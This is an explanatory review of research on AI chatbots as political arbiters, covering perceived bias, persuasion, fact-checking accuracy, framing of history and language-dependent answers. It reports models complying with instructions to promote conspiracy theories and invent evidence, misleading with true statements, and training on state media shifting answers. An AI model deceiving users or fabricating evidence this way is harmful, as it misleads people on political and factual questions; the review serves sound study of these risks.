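When the researchers asked afterwards, 54% of those with a slanted chatbot said it was biased. Their views had shifted about as much as those of people who hadn't noticed, though Fisher and colleagues warn that they had too few participants to rule out a difference. The people who noticed may also have had the most one-sided conversations, which would have made the slant easier to see and more persuasive. And some may have suspected a bias only when asked, too late to discount what the chatbot had told them.

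### Accusations and actual bias

The three studies seem to disagree about whether bias matters. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that an announced bias reduced ChatGPT's effect by over a quarter, He and colleagues found that a visible bias hardly mattered, and Fisher and colleagues found that noticing a bias made no measurable difference.

The findings differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. DiGiuseppe and Robison compared people who had read that ChatGPT was against them with people who had read nothing. In the experiments by He and colleagues, everyone knew which outlets the chatbots used, so the researchers could compare only a friendly partisan chatbot with a hostile one. If people slightly discount any openly partisan chatbot, even their own side's, both chatbots would have lost some influence and the comparison would have missed it. Chatbots that seemed moderate did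 better, which hints that this happened.

The experiments also differed in the wording of the cue and the beliefs they tested. A list of news outlets is a milder cue than a paragraph saying that the AI may be biased against your side. Participants had less reason to defend a headline they had just read, or an opinion about covenant marriage they had just formed, than a belief about taxes or immigration they may have held for years. Nobody has varied these factors within a single experiment, so their relative importance is unknown.

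The results suggest that suspicion is poor protection against biased chatbots. Accusing an accurate chatbot of bias reduced its influence, while strongly slanted chatbots influenced people who had received no warning. Political leaders who call AI "woke" can therefore weaken the effect of true corrections without making anyone better at spotting a real slant. Judging by the undirected warning, a general reminder that AI can be biased doesn't seem to help either. Warnings would help if they were more common when a chatbot really is slanted, but nothing ensures that partisan accusations follow that pattern.

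### If each camp picks its own

People who think a chatbot is against them can switch to another. Hall told Harrison that offering chatbots with different politics might make people feel less coerced, but he worried that they would hear only what they already believed. In a study by He and colleagues that offered a choice of chatbots, most liberals and most conservatives picked the one on their own side, and 75.4% of moderates picked the left-leaning one.

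Real products divide people less sharply. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared four AI systems and then chose one to help them answer questions, with payment for accuracy. Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was about 20 percentage points, so many people still chose a system favoured by the other party, but payment for accuracy evidently did not remove the gap.

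The choice may also change the chatbots. Companies train models partly on users' ratings, so a model with mostly Republican users could learn to please Republicans. For each small model they tested, Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies on simulated ratings, one from a 90% Democratic audience and one from a 90% Republican audience. The two copies then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new survey questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the model. For one very small model, drawing both copies' ratings from the whole public cut the difference from 32% to 4%. The study shows how chatbots could drift apart, but it isn't evidence that they are doing so, because the audiences were deliberately extreme and the questions mostly concerned opinions.

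People who use the same chatbot may get different answers, and they could get slightly partisan ones without having chosen a partisan chatbot. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users who revealed their politics in small talk before asking a political question. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Answers about climate change mostly stayed the same, although Grok conceded the most to sceptics. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) found that when an AI agent had stored notes that its user was a Republican, the first three sources it cited shifted to the right by about one source in every five answers. The shift was statistically significant for two of the six models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

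Some people still want a shared source. Stray and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write answers that gave one paragraph to each side, and these scored 0.68 with conservatives and 0.69 with liberals. Answers that took the reader's side scored only about 0.06 higher. The gap was much larger on some issues, especially for conservatives on abortion, and one participant objected that school vouchers did not have two sides. That objection would often be justified if the question were factual.

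If two political camps each trust only their own chatbot, they have no shared arbiter, but they could still reach the same conclusion if their chatbots do. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the accuracy rates imply that the left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots were both right about at least two thirds of headlines. A conservative can't easily blame liberal bias when his own chatbot labels a headline that flatters his side as false. In the second experiment, people lost trust in false headlines that suited their side, though they lost less trust in these than in other false headlines.

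That kind of agreement depends on rival chatbots using the same evidence, as these two did because the researchers made them consult fact-checkers. The agreement may also be incomplete. Before using the chatbots, liberals and conservatives trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press about equally. After picking their own chatbot and receiving correct verdicts, both groups trusted those headlines more, but conservatives trusted them slightly less than liberals did. This gap did not appear in the first experiment, where everyone used both chatbots.

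## Do people follow the AI when it is wrong?

Rival chatbots can bring political camps closer to the truth only if the answers they agree on are right. In the experiments by He and colleagues, people's trust in headlines moved toward the chatbots' verdicts both when they were right and when they were wrong. Those errors were accidental and fairly rare. A chatbot that argues as hard as it can for a false claim is a harder test of whether people can tell good arguments from bad ones.

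### When the AI argues for a falsehood

Costello and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 US adults. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100 continued. A model then argued for the theory with a random half of them and against it with the other half. Because everyone started out undecided, the researchers could compare persuasion in the two directions without comparing believers with sceptics, who differ in many other ways. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model arguing for a theory was usually promoting a falsehood.

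The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Average belief in the theory started at 55, rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it, and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference between these shifts could easily be due to chance, so arguing for the truth was not detectably more persuasive on average.

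Ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, did much the same in the second experiment. It followed the instruction to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it was told to argue for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it was told to argue against it. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o endorsed the idea and made up evidence for it.

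Debunking did produce large changes more often. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion. This may reflect a real advantage for the truth, but the scale could explain part of the difference. The average participant started above the midpoint, which left more room to fall than to rise. Someone who starts at 65, for example, can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

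People did not seem to notice that they were hearing worse evidence. In the first experiment, they rated the AI that promoted the theory higher for providing new information (6.15 vs. 5.14 out of 10) and for the strength of its arguments (4.11 vs. 3.84 out of 5). They also found it more collaborative, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading kind (0.52 vs. 0.37 points on a 7-point scale).

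These preferences may not hold generally. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and counted only conversations in which the model argued as instructed, ratings and trust were slightly higher for the debunking AI. But in the first two experiments, participants judged the two AIs about equally unbiased. This is worrying if people use AI as an arbiter, because it means an AI can argue for a falsehood without seeming less neutral.

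### Undoing the damage

Before they left, all participants who had heard the case for a theory read a statement saying that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a second AI, which had the transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended almost 6 points below where it had started. The participant who had reached 99% confidence in the spraying theory finished at 10%.

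The correction came within minutes, the researchers admitted the deception, and the second AI could target the exact claims that needed rebutting. Someone misled by a chatbot at home has none of these advantages. The admission also made it obvious which answer the researchers now hoped for, so the final ratings may overstate how completely people changed their minds.

### Misleading people with true statements

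In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Of the checkable claims it made in favour of a theory, 6% were false, down from 23%. Its arguments for a theory raised belief by 4.6 points, about two thirds less than in the first experiment. Debunking lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before.

The instruction reduced persuasion in two ways. First, the model did not promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Second, when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of what it had been in the second experiment. By rough arithmetic, the instruction removed about 7 points of persuasion, about 4 through weaker arguments and 3 through the model changing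 sides.

Paltering, which means misleading people by selecting and arranging true statements, may explain what remained. On the spraying theory, for example, a model could truthfully say that the US military seeded clouds over Vietnam to make it rain and kept the programme secret. If it doesn't add that cloud seeding has nothing to do with the trails behind airliners, the listener may become more suspicious without having heard anything false.

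Costello and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Six per cent of the claims were still false, and nobody tested which statements changed people's minds. There is some support for paltering in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Checking those conversations sentence by sentence would have found little wrong, yet belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

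### Four newer models

The fourth experiment compared four models that were among the most advanced at the time. All had their normal safeguards, and the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Share of its supporting claims that were false | Average change in belief |
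|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 openly refused in 15.6% of conversations, and in 62.5% it ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, which is why belief fell. So a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't promote falsehoods on request, but three of the four companies had not done so. Claude raised belief the most, even though its share of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini, so a model can mislead people without constantly making false claims.

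Promoting the theory changed what people would post in public less than debunking it did. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After promotion, it rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which was not quite statistically significant, and showed no reliable change with Gemini. People may be more careful about a claim when their reputation depends on it. If so, a misleading chatbot could change people's private beliefs without much effect on what they post on social media.

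### An early warning from ChatGPT 3.5

Most people who ask a chatbot for a fact-check are using one that nobody has told to mislead them, so accidental errors are the more common risk. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) studied such errors with ChatGPT 3.5, a model long since superseded. They showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT, some saw fact-checks by humans, and some saw none.

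ChatGPT correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. It was unsure about the other two false headlines and 13 of the true ones, and it called the remaining four true headlines false. Compared with people who saw no fact-checks, those who saw ChatGPT's were 12.75 percentage points less likely to believe the true headlines it called false and 9.12 points more likely to believe the false headlines it was unsure about. Overall, its fact-checks did not improve people's discernment between true and false headlines, whereas human fact-checks raised it by 18 points, mainly by increasing belief in true headlines.

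The second effect seems odd if "unsure" ought to leave belief roughly unchanged, but readers may have taken it as a sign that a headline was true. A reader who noticed how readily ChatGPT called other headlines false could reasonably have drawn that conclusion, and it would have been correct for 13 of the 15 headlines ChatGPT rated "unsure". The experiment doesn't show whether people reasoned this way, but it does suggest that readers interpret a source's doubt in light of its other verdicts.

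### How accurate are chatbots now?

The same team later tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, most released between late 2024 and early 2025. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), each model had to reproduce the ratings that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, had given to more than 6,000 claims. PolitiFact uses six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1 with a measure that gives each label equal weight. Random guessing would score about 0.16.

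Without any outside information, standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models built to reason at length before answering scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but it didn't help Google's models, which rarely cited anything. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database, the best score reached 0.90.

To reach that last figure, the model mostly had to recognise the claim and copy the answer, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's own verdict and the database search placed the right article among the top six results 98% of the time. The result shows that a chatbot can pass on a fact-check that people have already done, but it doesn't show much about how well a chatbot would judge claims that nobody has checked yet, such as those in the first hours after a shooting.

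The low scores also need careful interpretation, because the scale counts mistaking "Mostly true" for "Half true" as an error, and human fact-checkers disagree about such distinctions too. Stanford University's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that nearly 99% of the sources the search models cited were generally credible, but that the sources leaned left overall. That lean is a further difficulty for a source that needs the trust of both camps.

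Newer models make fewer errors per claim than those scores might suggest, but they still make errors often. In May 2026, researchers at Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave four models 3,135 prompts about politics and the news for *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). All four models could search the web. Newer versions have since replaced them.

| Model | Answers with at least one false claim | Checkable claims per answer | Share of claims that were false |
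|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

The same model looks very different in the first and last columns. Small error rates add up when an answer makes many claims. If 3% of claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with five claims has a 14% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 20 claims has a 46% chance. A false claim may also be a side detail that doesn't change the verdict.

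The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. An AI judge checked the claims and tended to reject some that human experts accepted, though the experts themselves agreed only moderately about what counted as false. The judge also ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so part of GPT-5.5's lead might come from a model agreeing with itself. Claude had the best sources of the four models, but Wilde and colleagues found a false claim in two fifths of its answers, so good citations don't guarantee an accurate answer.

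Chatbots did better on deliberate propaganda than the search engines people might use instead. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

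Chatbots also challenged the stories more often than search engines did, even though a search engine passed if only one relevant link on its first page avoided repeating the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers counted as failures still gave useful context.

Some answers opened with false information and gave the caveat much later. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI replied that the claim came from the French magazine Le Point. It actually came from a fake video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, which it repeated at the end. A reader who stopped after the opening would have been told that a respected magazine had reported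 the story.

A chatbot that declines to answer avoids repeating a falsehood but also leaves it uncorrected. *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (Axios, 2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that the rate at which chatbots spread false information doubled in the year to August 2025, as they declined fewer questions and gained access to the web. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond. A single "failure rate" can therefore combine refusals with misinformation, which affect readers differently.

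### More claims, more persuasion, more errors

Answers full of factual claims contain more errors and change more minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models between December 2024 and May 2025. They instructed each model to persuade the person of a particular position, using one of eight randomly chosen strategies. Most positions concerned policy, so the study measured changes in opinion more than changes in factual belief.

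Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, moving opinion by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values were less persuasive. Across the eight strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Of the models' 466,769 claims, 81% were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

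Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive features they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average AI in the study made 5.6 claims per conversation, 16.0% of them inaccurate. The combined AI would therefore make between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average AI.

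Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims. Plausibly, a model pushed to supply more facts runs short of good ones and starts producing doubtful ones, and listeners respond to the quantity because they can't check each claim as it arrives.

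If errors are a by-product, developers might be able to remove them without making a model less convincing. Two results suggest this is possible. One training method in the study raised the share of accurate claims by almost 5 percentage points without reducing persuasion, and GPT-4o debunked conspiracy theories about as well when Costello and colleagues told it to be truthful. The link between facts and persuasion also varies between models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that instructions to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT substantially less so.

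### Errors that favour one side

An AI arbiter's errors may not mislead both political camps equally. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Most of the models' statements were accurate, but in all three countries the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for the candidate on the right. According to Nature Asia (2025), this happened even though the models were explicitly told to remain truthful.

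In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that the models have more information about some positions than others. The training text might also contain more false claims in favour of these few candidates in particular, or the fact-checking could be slanted. An automated checker rated the statements. Its verdicts agree well with those of professional fact-checkers, but many Republicans think that fact-checkers favour the other side.

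These models made too many false claims on behalf of Carl's side, which isn't the bias he fears. If he asked one of them for the best case for his candidate, he would probably get a persuasive answer with more mistakes than Ruth would get for hers, and he might not discover them until an opponent checked. Arguing for a candidate is also a different task from judging a claim, so the study doesn't show that the models would favor one side when judging claims.

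Facts and evidence accounted for some of the persuasion, at least in Canada. A conversation with a model arguing for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, raised the share of people who intended to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points. A model instructed to avoid facts and evidence raised it by only 2.5 points, according to the supplement to the study by Lin and colleagues. In Poland, avoiding facts made no significant difference to voting intentions.

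### Can a user tell when the AI is wrong?

Since people can't reliably filter out an AI's errors during a conversation, its value depends heavily on how often it is right. Suppose an AI moves people 12 points towards whichever side it takes, roughly as GPT-4o did. If it is right 75% of the time, it moves them towards the truth by an average of 6 points, because the other 25% of conversations move them away from it. If it is right 95% of the time, the average is almost 11 points.

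In the earlier model, a reader needs good estimates of *a* and *b*, but the conversation provides poor ones. An answer can seem informative, well argued and unbiased whether or not it is true. Checking a claim, as Carl did with the vote totals, exposes invented evidence but not paltering. A chatbot might truthfully tell him that a neighbouring county had published more votes than registered voters, but leave out that the figure was a typing error, which the county corrected the next morning. If Carl looked up the original figure, he would find it. He is better protected if he also asks what the other side would say about it.

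Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer when he asks them to look at the evidence and sources again. This is one expert's experience, and asking again won't help much when good sources are scarce. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often in those cases.

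Greater trust in AI might make both its errors more harmful and its corrections more effective. In the four experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI more were more persuaded by it, whichever side it argued, while frequent AI users were less persuaded. Political identity made no reliable difference. These findings are correlational, but they don't suggest that people who trust AI follow it only when it is right.

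Better evidence about a model's reliability has to come from outside the conversation. Someone who asked GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 an ordinary question could not have known that, when asked to promote a falsehood, one would usually refuse and the other would usually comply. Independent tests can reveal such differences, but companies replace their models every few months, and a good result for one version is only weak evidence about the next.

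## Can an accurate account of history still shift political opinion?

An answer with no errors can still be slanted. The slant can come from a hidden instruction, as in the study by Fisher and colleagues, or from latent bias, which is a slant in a model's ordinary answers that nobody asked for. A chatbot's account of a strike a century ago may change what someone thinks about strikes, even if they only wanted to know what happened.

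Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested this with 1,912 US adults in the spring of 2024. Everyone read about two events. In 1968 a coalition of student groups, the Third World Liberation Front, campaigned for university courses on the histories of ethnic minorities. In the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. Each person read both accounts in one of four versions:

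- Wikipedia's articles, lightly edited for length;
- GPT-4o's default summaries, for which the model's only role was that of a historian and teacher;
- GPT-4o's summaries with a liberal framing, which the researchers produced by first giving the model liberal answers to questions from a national opinion survey;
- GPT-4o's summaries with a conservative framing, produced in the same way from conservative answers.

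All the GPT-4o summaries were factually accurate. After each account, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether teaching should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Groups with a significant difference on their own |
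|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | None |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | Liberals, moderates and conservatives |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | Conservatives |

The default summaries had a small effect (*d* = 0.14), equivalent to one reader in ten choosing an answer one step more liberal. Shu and colleagues describe it as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, but that is mainly because the average scores, 3.47 and 3.57, fall on either side of 3.5.

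It is also the least certain of the three effects. The difference was significant across all readers but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. That alone is weak evidence against an effect, because small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within each group.

The liberal framing moved all three groups by 0.18 to 0.21 points, while the conservative framing clearly moved only conservatives (by 0.17). Conservatives didn't resist the liberal version, so readers weren't simply rejecting accounts that didn't suit them. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have clashed with the model's own lean and produced a less effective text. Liberals may also have been harder to move on these issues.

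### Why the events were obscure

The researchers chose events that few Americans know much about. Karell told Dolan (2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*) that the study would probably have found no effect with better-known events, such as the September 11 attacks or the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, because many people already have firm opinions about them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot's account of the 2020 election would affect someone who is sure it was stolen. It is more relevant to the unfamiliar episodes that people bring up in such arguments, because the chatbot's version may be the first they read.

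Although the events were obscure, they involved issues that people already knew. Most Americans have some opinion about strikes, and student activism and diversity programmes were in the news at the time. Reading a few paragraphs about 1919 and 1968 seems to have slightly altered people's opinions on these issues. Nobody has tested whether such effects fade within days or, as Karell thinks possible, add up over many uses.

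Shifting political opinion is a different problem for an arbiter from getting facts wrong. Carl can check each statement in an account of a strike and find it true, and the account contains no verdict for him to discount. It may still change his view of whether strikes are justified, which is partly a question of values.

### Selection, order and wording

An account of the Seattle strike could open with shipyard workers who wanted higher pay after the war, then describe the kitchens where strikers served thousands of meals a day. Another could open with the mayor threatening martial law, then describe how the strikers went back to work without winning their demands. Both would be accurate, and each could even include the other's facts further down, but by then the reader would have an idea of who was being reasonable. The verbs matter too, since a writer can say that the same workers "walked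 out" or "shut down the city".

In *Experiment* (2025), the Latvian investigative news outlet Re:Baltica asked several chatbots about the Soviet occupation of the Baltic states. The Kremlin says the three countries joined the Soviet Union voluntarily in 1940. Most of the chatbots plainly called it an occupation. Claude, answering in Russian, described "events related to the accession of these countries to the USSR", then added that the Baltic states and most of the international community consider the period an occupation and annexation. The addition is true, but Claude used "accession" in its own description and attributed "occupation" to others, so a trusting reader could take the first as fact and the second as opinion.

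### Is GPT-4o biased, or is Wikipedia?

Shu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a latent liberal bias because its default summaries left readers more liberal than Wikipedia's articles did. This assumes that the two Wikipedia articles were neutral. If they leaned conservative, a balanced summary would have produced the same gap. The experiment can't rule this out because every group read some account of the events and gave its opinions only afterwards.

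Another yardstick is the midpoint between the averages for the two deliberately slanted versions, which is about 3.52. Wikipedia's readers averaged 0.05 points to the conservative side of that, and the default summaries' readers averaged 0.05 points to the liberal side, so by this measure GPT-4o was no more slanted than Wikipedia. But the midpoint may not be neutral either, because the conservative framing may have been weaker than the liberal one.

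Karell, Shu and their colleagues write in a companion paper, *Generating the Past* (2025), that no source can be unbiased and that they chose Wikipedia because people actually use it. Their experiment is therefore a good test of what happens when readers switch from Wikipedia to a chatbot, but a weaker test of which of the two is slanted. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell points to another advantage of Wikipedia, which is that anyone can see how its editors reached the current wording, whereas companies develop chatbots largely out of view.

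Shu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's ordinary summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, tended to have a liberal framing. The tendency remained when the researchers dropped the instruction to act as a historian, so it was not limited to the two summaries in the experiment.

The same model may lean the other way on other subjects. González Cantera and Bonacchi asked GPT-4o about three memorial sites linked to dictatorships in Spain, Argentina and Chile. They judged that its answers favoured dominant, government-aligned views, often with far-right rhetoric, particularly in Spanish. They relied on a close reading, so another reader might have judged some answers differently. Still, it is probably too simple to call GPT-4o's writing about the past liberal.

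The firmest result, which doesn't depend on Wikipedia, is that readers of the liberal and conservative summaries ended up 0.31 points apart. The same model wrote both summaries about the same events, so the framing must have caused the gap, whichever version is closer to neutral.

### What readers remembered

*Generating the Past* covers what people learned. Its larger experiment is evidently the same one, since it used the same versions and the same number of participants. Participants also answered factual questions whose answers appeared in all four versions. People who read GPT-4o's default summaries got more questions right than people who read Wikipedia (*d* = 0.48). The advantage was equally large in a smaller experiment with 193 people, which compared a GPT-4o summary with a post by labour historians at the University of Washington. But there the researchers had given the model the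 questions and answers before it wrote its summary, which probably contributed to the advantage.

Better recall could explain part of the shift in opinion. GPT-4o's summaries had shorter sentences and were easier to read, and a reader who remembers more of the strikers' story might sympathise with them more, even if the summary is balanced. But recall can't be the whole explanation, because readers of the conservative version remembered slightly more than readers of the default one, and their opinions moved in the opposite direction.

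Readers also learned the facts equally well from the slanted and default summaries. A history quiz would show that readers of the slanted summaries had learned the material, but not that their opinions had shifted.

Half of the participants saw a label identifying the text's author as an AI or a person, which made no significant difference to how much they remembered. Karell and colleagues tested the labels' effect only on recall, so we don't know whether the labels reduced the shift in opinion. They may not have, since labels did not significantly reduce the persuasiveness of AI-written policy messages in an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. An "AI" label also doesn't show the reader which way the text leans.

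### History that governments dispute

In the Seattle experiment, the researchers made sure the summaries were accurate. Nobody does this for ordinary users, and the risk of a misleading account is greater when a government has spent decades promoting its own version of events.

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 disputed events from 45 countries and regions. They paired each event's mainstream account with a distorted one that a government or political movement had promoted. Five fairly small models from the United States, China and France then answered neutral requests in English, in 11 formats ranging from a plain question to a museum label. Three other models judged whether each response was closer to the mainstream account. The share of responses not judged closer to it ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B.

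In these failures, models rarely endorsed the false version outright (at most 4.2% of failures for any model). Most often they softened or left out the worst facts, or presented the two versions as equally valid. Ortu and colleagues give the examples of calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict" and a state-made famine "agricultural difficulties". Models also invented facts. Asked to write a museum label about a 1957 Soviet industrial accident, one model described a dam bursting and killing hundreds, when the real accident was an explosion in a tank of radioactive waste.

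Requests for a fact-check or a textbook chapter produced some of the most accurate responses, while requests for social media posts, museum labels, debates and commemorative speeches produced the least accurate. This is partly because short formats leave things out, as a 280-character post must. But the pattern also suggests that people get more accurate history from these models by asking them to judge a claim than by asking them to write a caption.

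When the researchers explicitly requested the distorted version, between 81% and 97% of responses failed the test. But writing a patriotic speech on request is not quite the same as misinforming someone who sincerely wants to know. The percentages are also rough, because no historians took part and the researchers checked the judges against human raters on only 30 responses.

The Chinese model Qwen3-32B did nearly as well as the two American ones, with a failure rate of 13.9%. A model's country of origin matters much more when the questions concern that country's own politics. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* tested nine models from 2023 and 2025 on 145 questions about Chinese politics, including protests, dissidents and historical events. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of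 the time, while the five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but language made much less difference than the model's country of origin. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology doesn't fully explain it. The most likely explanation is that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict political content, although Pan and Xu note that their comparison can't prove this.

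Governments can also influence models that they don't regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large public collection of Chinese-language training text for passages from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 1.64% of documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The researchers then trained a small American model on 6,400 state-scripted articles. When they asked it in Chinese about China's government, its answers were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Commercial models also described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. State media in training data is a plausible source of latent bias that a model's developer didn't intend.

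### The same question in another language

The language of a question can affect the answer even in milder disputes. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 current models in 12 languages about 21 inventions that more than one country claims. The models named Alexander Popov, whom the Soviet Union celebrated as the inventor of radio, in 85% of answers in Russian and 48% of answers in other languages. They named Bi Sheng, the Chinese pioneer of movable type, in 98% of answers in Chinese and 79% of answers in other languages. They named the Wright brothers almost every time in every language. A mention did not necessarily mean credit, and only 4.6% of answers presented a single inventor as settled fact. The two models that did this most often, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-plus, came from different countries.

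*High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) reports a September 2023 test of three chatbots on Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, a more sensitive subject than who invented the radio. Google's Bard, since replaced by Gemini, was almost twice as likely to be inaccurate in Russian as in Ukrainian or English.

Asking a question in a country's language doesn't always produce answers that favour that country. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) covered four East Asian disputes, including one over the women whom Japan's wartime army forced into sexual slavery. Models' answers often matched South Korea's position when the question was in Korean, but rarely matched Japan's when it was in Japanese. The strength of the evidence may also matter. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025),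 models answered questions about the Holocaust in Romania nearly the same way in every language, but their answers in Hungarian differed on the population history of Transylvania, which Hungary lost to Romania after the First World War.

A chatbot can't easily be a shared arbiter between two countries if it gives each country's citizens a different account with no sign that the accounts differ. Users can get a fuller account by naming both sides in the question, but only if they already know there is another side. When Guey and colleagues named two rival inventors in the question, the share of answers that mentioned only one fell from 11.2% to 3.1%.

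## When is "what about…?" a fair objection?

Whataboutism is answering an accusation by pointing to a comparable wrong by the accuser or someone else. People mostly use the word as a criticism, but some of these comparisons are fair, and an arbiter that dismissed them all would sometimes ignore relevant evidence.

The term "whataboutism" seems to come from Northern Ireland. *Whataboutisms* (Bowell, 2023) quotes a 1974 letter to the Irish Times in which Sean O'Conaill complained about "the Whatabouts". They were people who answered every condemnation of IRA violence by bringing up a British wrong, such as Bloody Sunday, when soldiers shot dead fourteen civil rights marchers.

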